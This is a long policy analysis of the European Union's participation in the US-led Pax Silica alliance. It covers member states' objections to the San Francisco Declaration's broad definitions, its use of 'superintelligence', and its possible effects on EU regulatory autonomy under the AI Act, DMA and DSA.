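- Pax Silica complements the G7's work on critical raw materials, digital policy and economic security, and does not seek to replace it.

The Commission also stressed that the EU already worked closely on digital matters with Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. This was a fair answer to the charge that the EU was simply joining an American project, although the United States still led the alliance.

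The promise to consult the Council is the firmest of these assurances, because member states can hold the Commission to it and the 2016 judgment supports them. The Commission said it had received explicit commitments on the G7. The sentence on regulatory autonomy is the Commission's own description of what it was joining. The founding declaration contains no such reservation for the EU, so American officials could reasonably say they had never signed one.

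The Commission was joining on the understanding that the EU–US Joint Statement of August 2025 guaranteed Europe's access to advanced chips, and it intended to ask the United States to confirm that there would be no export restrictions. In the same trade deal, the EU was set to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, which is of little use if Washington can refuse to ship them. But the joint statement, like the Pax Silica text the EU was signing, is political and non-binding.

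The French demands for clarification had largely been met on paper, and the ambassadors approved the authorisation on 3 June. They did so without discussion, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026). The Council was due to adopt the decision formally on 8 June, again without debate.

A "senior official" from the Commission then travelled to the United States to sign on Tuesday 23 June. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed this two days later, according to Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026). He also said the Council had given the Commission a "crucial" mandate. Sending an official rather than a commissioner kept the occasion low-key.

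Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined in their own names at the opening of the same summit, as the risk analysis firm RANE (2026) noted, citing the Financial Times. Bertuzzi had already counted Greece as a member on 1 June. These national signatures matter because, although the EU sets the common rules on dual-use exports, national authorities issue the licences, and national governments take the final decision on whether to block a foreign investment. The Commission can speak for Europe on trade and regulation, but it cannot promise how the Dutch government will decide on ASML's next licence application.

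In early July, when a European delegation was in the United States to prepare a separate dialogue on technology, Regnier told Axios that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation" (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

### The signatures expected in November

When the Council approved the EU's participation, the alliance's basic text was its founding declaration. The San Francisco Declaration added descriptions of the assets to protect and five working groups, which looks very much like the kind of change in substance on which the Commission had promised in June to consult. Under the 2016 judgment, approval of one text does not entitle the Commission to sign a different one, even within the same initiative.

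It is unclear how far the EU got with this procedure. Member states had raised their objections by 12 November and were still coordinating when the first ten governments signed on 15 November. It is not known whether the ambassadors or ministers voted afterwards. On 16 November the Financial Times expected the Commission to sign within the week, so it presumably had reason to think an agreement was close. That timetable was feasible, since in June the Council's formal decision was scheduled for just five days after the ambassadors' approval.

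Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands, which the Financial Times expected to sign alongside the Commission, did not need the Council's permission in the same way. They could sign for matters under national control, as they had done with the founding declaration. They were expected to sign in the same week as the Commission, which suggests that they preferred to act together, perhaps because some governments had worried in the spring that Washington might try to divide the EU. Finland and Greece had also signed the founding declaration, but the newspaper did not name them.

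There is no confirmation that any of the four signed. It is also unknown whether negotiators changed the wording for them after 15 November.

The lists of signatories published since then don't settle the question. Times of Oman named the same ten countries on 18 November, before the end of the week in which the Europeans were supposed to sign. Bureaucracy Times published the same list on 3 December, but its article was datelined 17 November. The latest count written after that week is from Science and Technology Daily, which on 25 November still referred to the United States and nine other participants. This is weak evidence, because the newspaper was describing the original signing and may have left out governments that joined later.

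As of early December, the United Kingdom is therefore the only European country whose signature is certain. If the Commission has signed, the Council should have approved it beforehand, and a record of that decision would be the best place to look for the conditions member states attached.

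## The objection that the definitions are too vague

Some EU member states thought that the San Francisco Declaration defined "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" too broadly, and they asked for clearer, more objective criteria. They feared that Washington would otherwise have too much discretion and could use supply-chain security as a reason to press its allies into new technology restrictions, according to 观察者网, citing Euronews. On 11 November, four days before the signing, member states authorised the Commission to negotiate with the United States. That left little time to rewrite the definitions.

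### What the definitions contain

Both definitions name certain kinds of things, link them to the supply chains of "Super Intelligence" (SI), and describe the events and harm that the signatories want to prevent. The table is based on the account in Times of Oman.

| Part of the definition | Sensitive technologies | Critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of things | Goods, software, materials, knowledge, components, production inputs, manufacturing capabilities | Ports, terminals, transport, communications, logistics, energy networks, digital platforms |
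| Link to AI | Essential to SI supply chains | Supports SI supply chains and essential services |
| Events to prevent | Theft, illicit transfer, acquisition by hostile actors | Disruption, degradation, hostile control, exposure of data |
| Harm | Military or intelligence advantage, undue economic leverage, risks to national and economic security | Significant harm to economic functions and essential services |

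"Production inputs" is the broadest term. A chip factory needs lithography machines, the machines need extremely smooth mirrors, and the mirror maker needs polishing equipment. The factory also needs electricity and very pure water. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, a think-tank essay on the alliance as a whole, includes both among the inputs that economic security requires.

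Hardly anyone would call water a sensitive technology, so officials would have to decide which inputs count. The word "essential" could help, but it has two possible meanings. An input may be essential because nobody can make chips without it, or because only one or two companies can supply it. Water is essential only in the first sense, while the mirrors in ASML's most advanced machines are essential in both, since the German company Zeiss makes all of them. The second reading would give a much shorter and more useful list.

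"Knowledge" is hard to contain because engineers take it to jobs abroad and doctoral students present it at conferences. EU export law also covers technical knowledge, but it exempts basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. The published summaries of the declaration mention no such exemptions.

Deciding what counts as "undue economic leverage" requires a political judgment. Most of the signatories would probably say that China's control of rare earth refining gives it undue leverage. Dutch control of lithography also gives leverage, which other signatories presumably accept because the Netherlands is a friendly country. The judgment therefore depends on which countries count as hostile. The governments have published no list of these, and Israel and Qatar, which both signed, might write very different ones.

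The definition of sensitive technologies may not be limited to those whose theft or transfer could cause harm. In Times of Oman's wording, sensitive technologies "include" these. If the declaration uses the word in the same way, they are only examples, and other technologies could qualify simply by being essential. It is also unclear whether critical infrastructure must support both AI and essential services. A hospital's power supply, for example, supports an essential service but has little to do with AI.

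### The definitions the EU already uses

Many ordinary products have both civilian and military uses, so the EU's export control law, the Dual-Use Regulation of 2021, relies on a list of several hundred pages. The list has ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace, and many entries give technical thresholds.

The entry for lithography shows how precise these can be. In 2023, it covered machines whose light had a wavelength below 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), and machines that could print features of 45 nanometres or less. The list gave a formula for the second test:

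smallest feature = 0.35 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. ASML's best machines using 193-nanometre light had a numerical aperture of 1.35, which gives a result of about 50 nanometres. So they fell just outside the list, even though chipmakers could use them to print much finer patterns by exposing each wafer several times.

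The European Commission used much broader terms in a recommendation of October 2023. It named ten technology areas as critical for the EU's economic security:

- advanced semiconductors
- artificial intelligence
- quantum technologies
- biotechnologies
- advanced connectivity, navigation and digital technologies
- advanced sensing
- space and propulsion
- energy technologies
- robotics and autonomous systems
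- advanced materials, manufacturing and recycling

The recommendation's list of ten areas is at least as wide as the San Francisco definition, since it includes biotechnology and space even where they have no link to AI. However, the recommendation only asked member states to assess risks with the Commission, starting with the first four areas. It did not require companies in any of the ten areas to get a licence.

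For infrastructure, the closest equivalent is the Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022. It defines critical infrastructure as whatever is necessary to provide an essential service, and an essential service as one that is crucial for society, the economy, public health and safety, or the environment. These definitions are also broad, but the directive covers only eleven sectors and requires each member state to identify the critical organisations in them by July 2026. Governments must consider how many people depend on the service, how large the provider's market share is and whether there are alternatives. They then notify the chosen organisations, most of which must assess their risks, take protective measures and report serious incidents.

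### List-based and purpose-based rules

A list-based rule covers products that match a description. An exporter can usually tell whether a product is covered by comparing its specifications with the list entry, and two officials who do so should reach the same result. But a manufacturer can design a product to fall just below the threshold, and new technology may fit no entry. Lists are also slow to change. Much of the EU's list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia can block additions. In 2025 the Commission added quantum computers and more chip-making equipment to the EU list without waiting for Wassenaar members to agree.

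A purpose-based rule covers a product based on what someone could do with it, or what harm would follow if the wrong person had it. It can apply to a new technology immediately, and nobody can avoid it by slightly changing a product's design. But the exporter has to predict how an official will judge the risk, and officials in different countries may disagree.

The Dual-Use Regulation combines a list with a purpose-based rule. Under that rule, even an unlisted product needs a licence if the exporter knows, or the authorities warn, that the buyer intends it for certain uses, such as chemical weapons. The rule is fairly predictable because it specifies the uses and who gives the warning. The San Francisco definitions are also purpose-based, but they specify no authority or procedure. Member states could therefore have addressed much of their concern by asking for a procedure, which would probably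 have been easier to negotiate than a list.

### An ASML lithography machine

ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print with 13.5-nanometre light and are needed to make the most advanced chips. It also dominates the market for immersion machines, which shine 193-nanometre light through a thin film of water. Its only established competitor in immersion is the Japanese company Nikon. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, so export rules matter a great deal to it.

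The San Francisco definition covers both the newest EUV model and a twenty-year-old machine that prints simple chips for washing machines. It doesn't distinguish between them, although a factory might need either one.

Dutch licensing makes much finer distinctions. When ASML applies to a Dutch customs office for an export licence, the government examines the customer, the intended use and the risk that someone will divert the machine. EUV machines are on the EU list. In 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government let a licence for a Chinese customer expire, and ASML did not deliver the machine.

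The EU list did not cover immersion machines, so the Netherlands created a national rule for them, which the Dual-Use Regulation allows for reasons of public security. From September 2023, ASML needed a licence to export the NXT:2000i and later immersion models outside the EU. The rule named no country but was widely understood to be mainly about China. Later that year the government partly revoked a licence, which affected a small number of Chinese customers.

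In October 2023 the United States restricted shipments of two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, to certain advanced Chinese factories. It claimed authority over the Dutch machines because they contained American parts. The Netherlands added both models to its own rule in September 2024, and ASML then applied to The Hague instead of Washington for export licences. In April 2025 the Dutch government extended the licensing requirement to some measuring and inspection equipment.

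### A container terminal in Rotterdam

The dual-use list has no entry for container terminals because they cannot be exported, although customs officers may stop listed goods that pass through one. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers ports and the companies that operate equipment in them. The Dutch government decides whether a particular terminal is important enough to be covered, and notifies the operator if it is.

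The San Francisco Declaration names ports and terminals, but a terminal must also support SI supply chains or essential services to qualify. If only chipmaking machines count, a Rotterdam terminal might not qualify on supply-chain grounds, because ASML usually sends its machines by air. If the metals, electrical equipment and electronics that travel by sea also count, almost any large terminal would.

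Ownership would be more contentious. In 2025 a subsidiary of the Hong Kong conglomerate CK Hutchison operated some of Rotterdam's largest container terminals. An American official might call this a risk of hostile control, while a Dutch official might see a commercial operator that had been there for years. The declaration's definition provides no way to settle the disagreement.

The cargo-verification platform that the State Department plans for Panama could raise similar questions in Europe. Bureaucracy Times found that the proposed funding also covers possible expansion to other countries, though the department has not named Rotterdam. Applicants may propose their own technical standards, and the winner's standards could affect how easily other ports can connect to the platform.

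### A European cloud platform

A cloud platform rents out computing power and storage over the internet. The dual-use list controls goods, software and technology, and has no entry for an ordinary cloud service, though it may cover some of the equipment in the data centre. A customer who uses the platform to send controlled chip designs to someone outside the EU may also need a licence, because electronic transfers count as exports.

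Other EU texts deal with cloud computing more directly. The Commission's 2023 recommendation lists it under artificial intelligence, one of its critical technology areas. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive lists cloud providers under digital infrastructure but leaves most of their duties to a separate EU cybersecurity law.

Under the San Francisco Declaration, the same platform could count as critical infrastructure because of its data centres and networks, and as a sensitive technology because of the software that distributes work among thousands of chips. Only the second classification would be likely to limit which foreign customers the company can serve. A European provider trying to compete with much larger American companies would find such limits harder to live with than stricter cybersecurity rules.

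### A freely downloadable AI model

Companies such as the French developer Mistral publish some of their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run them. The EU's dual-use controls generally exempt software that is available for anyone to pass on without restriction. A model published on those terms would normally be exempt, however capable it was.

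The declaration's definition is much harder to apply to models whose weights anyone can download. Weights are software, and a very capable model might give a hostile army or intelligence service an advantage. But a transfer can hardly be illicit when the developer has let everyone take a copy. Such a model also gives little economic leverage, because nobody can threaten to withhold something that is already on thousands of computers. If governments still decided that it was sensitive, they would have to act before publication, since they could not recall it afterwards.

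The United States has exempted these models before. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued export controls on the weights of the most capable AI models, but the controls did not cover weights that developers had published. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

### Breadth in statements of principle

Critics object that the definitions are too broad. They assume that a broad term lets the strongest member decide what it covers, so European companies could face restrictions their own governments did not choose.

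The four cases support the claim that the terms are broad. But breadth is normal in a statement of principle, and the Commission's ten technology areas are a European example. The EU signed the founding declaration in June without any definition of the two terms, so rejecting a broad definition in November is somewhat odd. Radar Digital points out that specific measures will depend on the participants' later decisions, so the text does not need the precision of a licensing rule.

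This is a good reply as far as the wording goes, but under the EU texts, a member state or an EU institution turns the broad category into specific decisions, which a company can often challenge in court. The San Francisco Declaration has only its proposed working groups, whose powers are unknown. Member states were therefore reasonable to worry more about the declaration than about their own equally broad texts.

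### Who would interpret the terms

When a text leaves hard cases open, the most influential party often settles them. In Pax Silica, that party is the United States, which convenes the meetings and whose companies design most of the advanced AI chips the other members want. Its August letter about China's AI framework already went beyond the founding text.

Europeans had recent experience of this. 观察者网 cites the Biden administration's 2025 framework for AI chip exports, which sorted countries into groups with different access to advanced chips. Some EU members got worse terms than others, and the EU feared that this would disrupt its single market. The comparison is imperfect because the framework was a binding American regulation, not a shared declaration, but it shows that Washington's idea of a trusted partner can exclude parts of the EU.

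Working groups could reduce the imbalance by agreeing on narrower terms. European governments could, for example, propose that an input counts as essential only if it has very few suppliers. Helberg said at the Hudson Institute that the groups would "leverage the unique expertise of each partner country". That should give the Netherlands considerable authority on lithography, since Dutch engineers know better than anyone which machines and parts are hard to replace.

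The important decisions may not be made in these groups. An ORF America essay describes Pax Silica as a "hub-and-spoke" model, in which the United States combines the common declaration with separate agreements with each partner. The essay presents this as a strength because it lets Washington use what each country does best. But a smaller partner could also have to negotiate alone with the United States over the meaning of a term that all the members share.

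Vague terms can also help the weaker side. If the United States said that an old lithography machine was sensitive, the Dutch government could answer that the machine was not essential to AI, and nothing in the definition would prove that wrong. A precise common list would remove that option. Governments that want room to make their own decisions may be better off with a vague text, as long as they are prepared to resist pressure over its meaning.

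### Restrictions that governments did not choose

Each signatory keeps its own licensing system, and the declaration cannot add a machine to the Dutch list. This is the strongest reply to the European complaint, but the history of ASML's licences makes it less reassuring. The Dutch government made every decision on its national rule, but after years of American pressure. For the two older immersion models, the United States first imposed its own restriction, and the Netherlands took over the licensing about a year later.

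*EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a stronger version of the complaint. Ding Chun, who directs the Center for European Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, warned in June that Europe might face "extraterritorial constraints" from the United States on chips and AI equipment, and be forced to buy more American products. The newspaper has an interest in discouraging European membership, and neither declaration obliges anyone to buy American goods. ASML's experience does support his warning about extraterritorial constraints, but the United States imposed them two years before Pax Silica existed. Staying out of the alliance would not end those constraints, because Dutch machines would still contain American parts.

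Dutch policy is also more than a copy of American policy. When the Dutch government announced its national rule in March 2023, it gave three aims: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable military uses, to prevent unwanted long-term dependencies, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. The second is close to the concern about undue economic leverage in the San Francisco Declaration. The Netherlands had already adopted a purpose almost as broad as the declaration's, but it then translated that purpose into particular models and technical thresholds.

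The declaration could still have some effect on individual licensing decisions, because the Dual-Use Regulation requires national authorities to consider their country's foreign and security policy. The customer and the intended use would probably matter more.

The breadth of the definitions could matter more to a small European supplier of chemicals, pumps or lens coatings that has never needed an export licence than to ASML. Detailed rules already cover ASML's main products, and the Dutch government knows its business well. If a working group decided that a small supplier's product was an essential input, the company might only find out when its government proposed a new control.

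## The dispute over the word superintelligence

The definitions in the San Francisco Declaration depend on another term, "Super Intelligence" (SI). A technology counts as sensitive if it is essential to SI supply chains, so officials need to know what SI is before they can decide which technologies qualify. On 12 November, Euronews listed "a terminology clash over superintelligence" among the European concerns. The article's Polish edition, *Trump chce rozszerzyć sojusz AI, UE oponuje* (2026), called it a dispute over the term itself. European governments evidently disliked the word, but their reasons are less clear.

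### How the State Department uses the term

According to Times of Oman, the State Department applies the term SI to an era, to supply chains and to a "technology stack", and the term appears in the descriptions of three of the five working groups.

When the department refers to SI supply chains and the SI "stack", SI looks like a new name for AI, since most of what the department associates with the term already exists. The supply chains run through today's ports, power grids and chip factories. The word "stack" was already used in an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025 to promote exports of the "American AI technology stack", meaning chips, data centres, models and applications.

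The signed text almost certainly uses the term too, because the footnote explaining that SI means AI for some participants would make little sense in a press release issued only on behalf of the State Department. It is not known which participants asked for the footnote, or whether the European complaints a few days earlier contributed to the request.

American officials seem to have adopted the term "superintelligence" late. The founding declaration of December 2025 and the State Department's letter of the following August were both about AI. *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (IANS, 2026) reports that Helberg presented a "Declaration on AI Opportunity" at the June summit. "Superintelligence" probably entered the alliance's official vocabulary between August and November, although officials may have used it earlier in speeches or drafts. European governments that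 joined in June therefore joined an alliance on AI.

Several news outlets replaced the new term, "superintelligence", with "artificial intelligence" or "AI", so readers of their articles would not have known that the wording had changed. Radar Digital described the working group on SI adoption as one on the adoption of artificial intelligence, and Bureaucracy Times wrote "advanced AI adoption". The headline in Deccan Chronicle referred to "AI Supply Chains".

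### What superintelligence usually means

Artificial intelligence is any software that does tasks associated with human intelligence, including spam filters and chess programs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. Superintelligence is AI far beyond that level. A chess program that beats the world champion is superhuman at chess, but it is neither an AGI nor a superintelligence because it cannot do anything else.

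The best-known definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom described three possible forms. One would think like a human but much faster, another would combine many lesser minds, and the third would surpass humans in quality of thinking, as humans surpass other animals. His definition sets no numerical threshold, and much of the book is about how people could lose control of such a system.

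AI companies use the word more loosely. Meta named a division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence" that would help people pursue their own goals. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) is about a system that diagnoses difficult cases more accurately than doctors do. That ability is limited to one profession, but Bostrom's definition requires superiority in nearly all fields.

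OpenAI's leaders use the word in a sense closer to Bostrom's, to mean a future system that people could still decide not to build. In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web.

Political campaigners have mostly used the word to describe a danger. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which it described as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely, and strong public support.

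The European press has used it in the same way. EUalive's *Will superintelligence kill us?* (2026), a commentary by the Brussels journalist Georgi Gotev, appeared in September, the week after the researcher Jacob Coxon's public warning had brought the debate into ordinary politics. Gotev also distrusted the companies' motives, because they wanted Washington to restrict the cheaper open models that compete with theirs. But a proposal two months later to promote the "adoption" of SI must have sounded strange to a European official who had followed that debate.

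### The American bill to ban it

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to the magazine Reason, the bill would prohibit superintelligent AI, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law.

The bill also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits, so a system could be illegal before it was superintelligent. This makes sense if legislators want to prevent superintelligence, since a ban that applied only once it existed would come too late. But it also makes the ban much wider. Reason argued in a headline that the bill would criminalise today's AI.

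Two months after the bill was introduced, the State Department asked foreign governments to help secure the foundations of an SI era. If SI has its usual meaning, the department was asking them to prepare for something that some American legislators want to criminalize. If SI means AI, the request conflicts much less with the bill, although the bill's pause and its precursor rule would still affect the most advanced systems. European governments could reasonably ask which meaning they were endorsing.

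### The terms in EU law

The AI Act does not use the word superintelligence. Its broadest category is the AI system, which it defines as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition covers both a program that ranks job applications and the most capable chatbot.

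A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. The model is the trained component, and it becomes part of an AI system when someone adds, for example, a chat interface. The European Commission suggested a rough test in its July 2025 guidelines: a model that can generate text, images or video generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations.

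Some general-purpose models also pose what the act calls systemic risk. This risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could seriously affect the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A computer performing a trillion operations per second would need about 317,000 years to reach that threshold.

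A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its abilities and number of users. Developers of models with systemic risk have extra duties, including testing and reporting serious incidents.

### An example with numbers

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, shows how the categories work. It has about 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns during training. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Engineers usually estimate the training operations for this kind of model as follows:

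operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The factor of six is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct the model's errors. For Llama 3.1 405B the formula gives:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The result is nearly four times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The smallest model in the same family has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 7.2 × 10^23 operations. That is enough to count as a general-purpose model under the Commission's guidelines, but far below the systemic-risk threshold.

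| Term | Main test | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Infers from input how to generate outputs | Yes, once built into a product |
| General-purpose AI model | Competent at a wide range of distinct tasks | Yes |
| Model with systemic risk | Capabilities of the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 operations | Presumed |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | Greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains | No |
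| SI (San Francisco Declaration) | The coming stage of AI, or simply AI | Depends on the signatory |

None of the AI Act's categories matches SI. If SI means AI, the closest category is the AI system, which also includes very simple products that nobody would associate with a coming era. If SI means superintelligence, the closest is the model with systemic risk, which already includes a 2024 model that makes many mistakes.

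A superintelligent model could fall outside that category, because better training methods might let developers build it with fewer than 10^25 operations. The Commission would then have to designate it individually. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release, so a company that kept a superintelligence in its laboratory might argue that the rules for general-purpose models did not yet apply.

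### A term without legal meaning

The simplest explanation for the European objection is that officials did not want to sign a text whose main term has no meaning in EU law. Member states have asked for clearer criteria, and that request would also make sense for "superintelligence", but no named official is known to have made this argument about the word.

The meaning of SI affects what the declaration covers. For example, some hearing aids use a small AI model to separate speech from background noise. A German company's chips for these hearing aids might be essential to an SI supply chain if SI means AI, but clearly are not if it means AI far beyond human ability. The newest lithography machines qualify under either reading. The wide reading would matter to thousands of European companies that have nothing to do with the most advanced AI.

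The objection is weaker than it looks. The founding declaration did not define AI either, and the EU signed it. But European officials who need a definition of AI can use the one in the EU's own AI Act, while for superintelligence they would have to ask Washington. The footnote solves much of this problem for any government entitled to rely on it.

### A goal the EU has not adopted

Signing might also look like support for building superintelligence. The AI Act aims to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, and no EU law sets a goal of creating machines that surpass people at nearly everything. In September, Euronews' *União Europeia* (2026) asked whether the EU could rein in AI, despite a promise of restraint by Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. She would not want to be seen endorsing superintelligence two months later.

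The best explanation for why a single word could cause trouble is that it changes what the working group appears to promote, though this is analysis and European officials are not reported to have said it. In October 2025 the Commission published its Apply AI Strategy, which promotes the use of AI in health care, manufacturing, energy and other sectors. A working group on "adoption of AI in key sectors" would fit that strategy almost perfectly. If "AI" were replaced with "SI" (superintelligence), the group could seem to promote a technology that many people fear, even if its work were the same.

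The declaration deals mainly with protecting supply chains and contains no call to build superintelligence. Governments could want that protection whatever they think of superintelligence. To enforce a ban on it, for example, they would need to know who had the most advanced chips. However, the group on adoption goes beyond protection, and the choice of word matters there.

### A forecast

Describing an SI era as emerging also implies a prediction. European governments might hesitate to endorse it because researchers disagree about when, or whether, AI will become superintelligent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. AI has advanced very quickly since then, so these dates may be too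 late, but the wide range is a good reason not to write one forecast into a diplomatic text.

Forecasts of superintelligence can also influence policy. Governments that expect it within a few years may accept emergency spending or sudden restrictions that they would otherwise examine for longer. American negotiators could use the word to argue that there is no time for Europe's usual procedures.

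This too is analysis, and the EU's own record does not support it well. Von der Leyen told a budget conference in May 2025 that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, and that "now we expect this to happen already next year". Scientists later asked her to retract the statement. Approaching human reasoning falls far short of superintelligence, but the Commission can hardly object in principle to officials making bold predictions about AI. Most of the declaration would make sense even if the forecast were wrong, since Europe would still depend on Chinese rare earths.

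### The case for the term

A chip factory takes several years to build, and a mine often takes more than ten, so governments planning supply chains now should consider the AI of the 2030s. "AI" is an old term, broad enough to cover spam filters. A separate term could help officials concentrate on what the most capable future systems will need.

A loose term also stays useful longer than a technical threshold. When EU legislators set their threshold at 10^25 operations, only a few models came near it, but by 2024 Meta was giving away a model that exceeded it. Companies and investors already talk about superintelligence, so diplomats who avoided the word could seem out of touch with the industry they want to protect.

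The State Department has not made good use of these advantages. It applies SI to the whole existing supply chain, so the term does not make the useful distinction between future systems and present ones. The footnote removes any remaining precision by allowing some signatories to read SI as plain AI.

Judging by the same footnote, the dispute should be easy to settle. The EU could ask to join the participants for whom SI means AI, or the Commission could record that interpretation in a statement to the Council, as it did with its assurances in June. Washington would lose nothing of practical value, because the declaration would still cover the same ports, machines and minerals.

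## The objection that the pact limits Europe's freedom to regulate

Euronews reported that EU countries' concerns about the San Francisco Declaration included risks to the EU's regulatory autonomy, which is its freedom to make and enforce its own rules, such as those on AI. No government seems to have published its reasoning, but it is fairly easy to infer from the US campaign against European digital laws since early 2025.

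A government can sign away some of this freedom in a treaty. It can also formally keep the freedom but find it expensive to use, as the EU did with its ban on hormone-treated beef. In 1998 the World Trade Organization ruled that the ban broke trade rules the EU had accepted. The EU kept the ban, and the following year the United States put 100% tariffs on European goods worth $116.8 million a year.

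The San Francisco Declaration creates no legal duties, so the European worry must be that signing might make it harder for the EU to keep or enforce laws that Washington dislikes.

### The AI Act's duties

The AI Act's duties depend on how much harm a system could do and on who makes or uses it. Suppose a Spanish company uses an American language model to build software that ranks job applicants. The American developer must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents.

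The Spanish company has more duties, because the act classes recruitment as a high-risk use. It must manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records and design the software so that a person can override it. An employer that buys the software must put trained staff in charge of it and tell applicants about it. A cinema that used the same American model to recommend films would have almost none of these duties.

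The act also binds foreign companies that sell in the EU, the sort of "extraterritorial reach" that Helberg promised to resist. European officials could answer that American export controls extended to Dutch lithography machines in much the same way.

In the EU, developers of general-purpose models risk fines of up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, or €9 billion for a company with sales of €300 billion. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasted these fines with a pledge that the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed at the White House on 29 September. The pledge to keep their AI in check has no legal force.

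### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act's duties apply in stages. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed some of the largest, those for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). It also added a ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people.

| Part of the AI Act | Who mainly bears the duties | Start |
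|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as social scoring | Sellers and users of the systems | February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | Developers | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Ban on nudification apps | Sellers and users of the systems | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | Developers, and the organisations that use the systems | 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
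| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Manufacturers | 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) |

The postponed duties fall on thousands of European companies, including the Spanish firm in the example. The rules for general-purpose models, which matter most to the big American developers, stayed on schedule. If the EU had amended the act mainly to please Washington, it would probably have postponed those rules.

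### The Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act

Two other EU laws cause more anger in Washington than the AI Act. One is the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for the largest online platforms, known as gatekeepers. Apple, for instance, must let iPhone users in the EU install apps from other companies' stores. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated violations. The law also affects AI. In January 2026 the Commission started a procedure to specify how Google must open features of its Android phone software to rival AI assistants.

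The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to deal with illegal content and explain their decisions to users. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce wider risks, for example to elections or children. Fines under the act can reach 6% of turnover. The Commission opened a DSA investigation in January 2026 after Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produced sexualised images of real people.

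American officials complain that these laws single out American companies. Of the first seven companies the Commission designated as gatekeepers, five were American. The Commission replies that it applies the same size thresholds to every company, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was also among the seven. Both descriptions are accurate because most of the very large platforms in Europe are American.

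### The argument in four steps

The European objection probably runs like this:

1. The San Francisco Declaration asks its signatories to work on shared policy frameworks for innovation.
2. Such frameworks would cover the regulation of AI.
3. Washington treats EU digital rules as trade barriers.
4. Signing would therefore add to the pressure on the EU to weaken those rules.

### What the policy working group might do

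One of the five proposed working groups would deal with "pro-innovation policy frameworks". Times of Oman describes the groups as a way for participating countries to coordinate policies. That could mean a few meetings a year at which officials compare their laws, or an attempt to write common principles. The governments have published no mandate for the group, so the European claim that the frameworks would be "shared" is partly a guess.

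Earlier cooperation of this kind did not stop the EU from legislating. From 2021 to 2024 the EU and the United States discussed technology policy in a joint Trade and Technology Council, whose experts agreed on definitions for 65 AI terms in 2023. The EU adopted the AI Act the following year. But the Biden administration had some sympathy for regulating AI, and the Trump administration has very little.

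By "pro-innovation" policy, Helberg appears to mean lighter regulation, though the phrase could also cover subsidies, research or easier building permits for data centres, none of which would threaten the AI Act. In his February testimony to Congress, he used the phrase under the heading of policy alignment, together with his promise to resist foreign rules. New India Abroad also quoted him as objecting to "censorship", the Trump administration's usual charge against the DSA.

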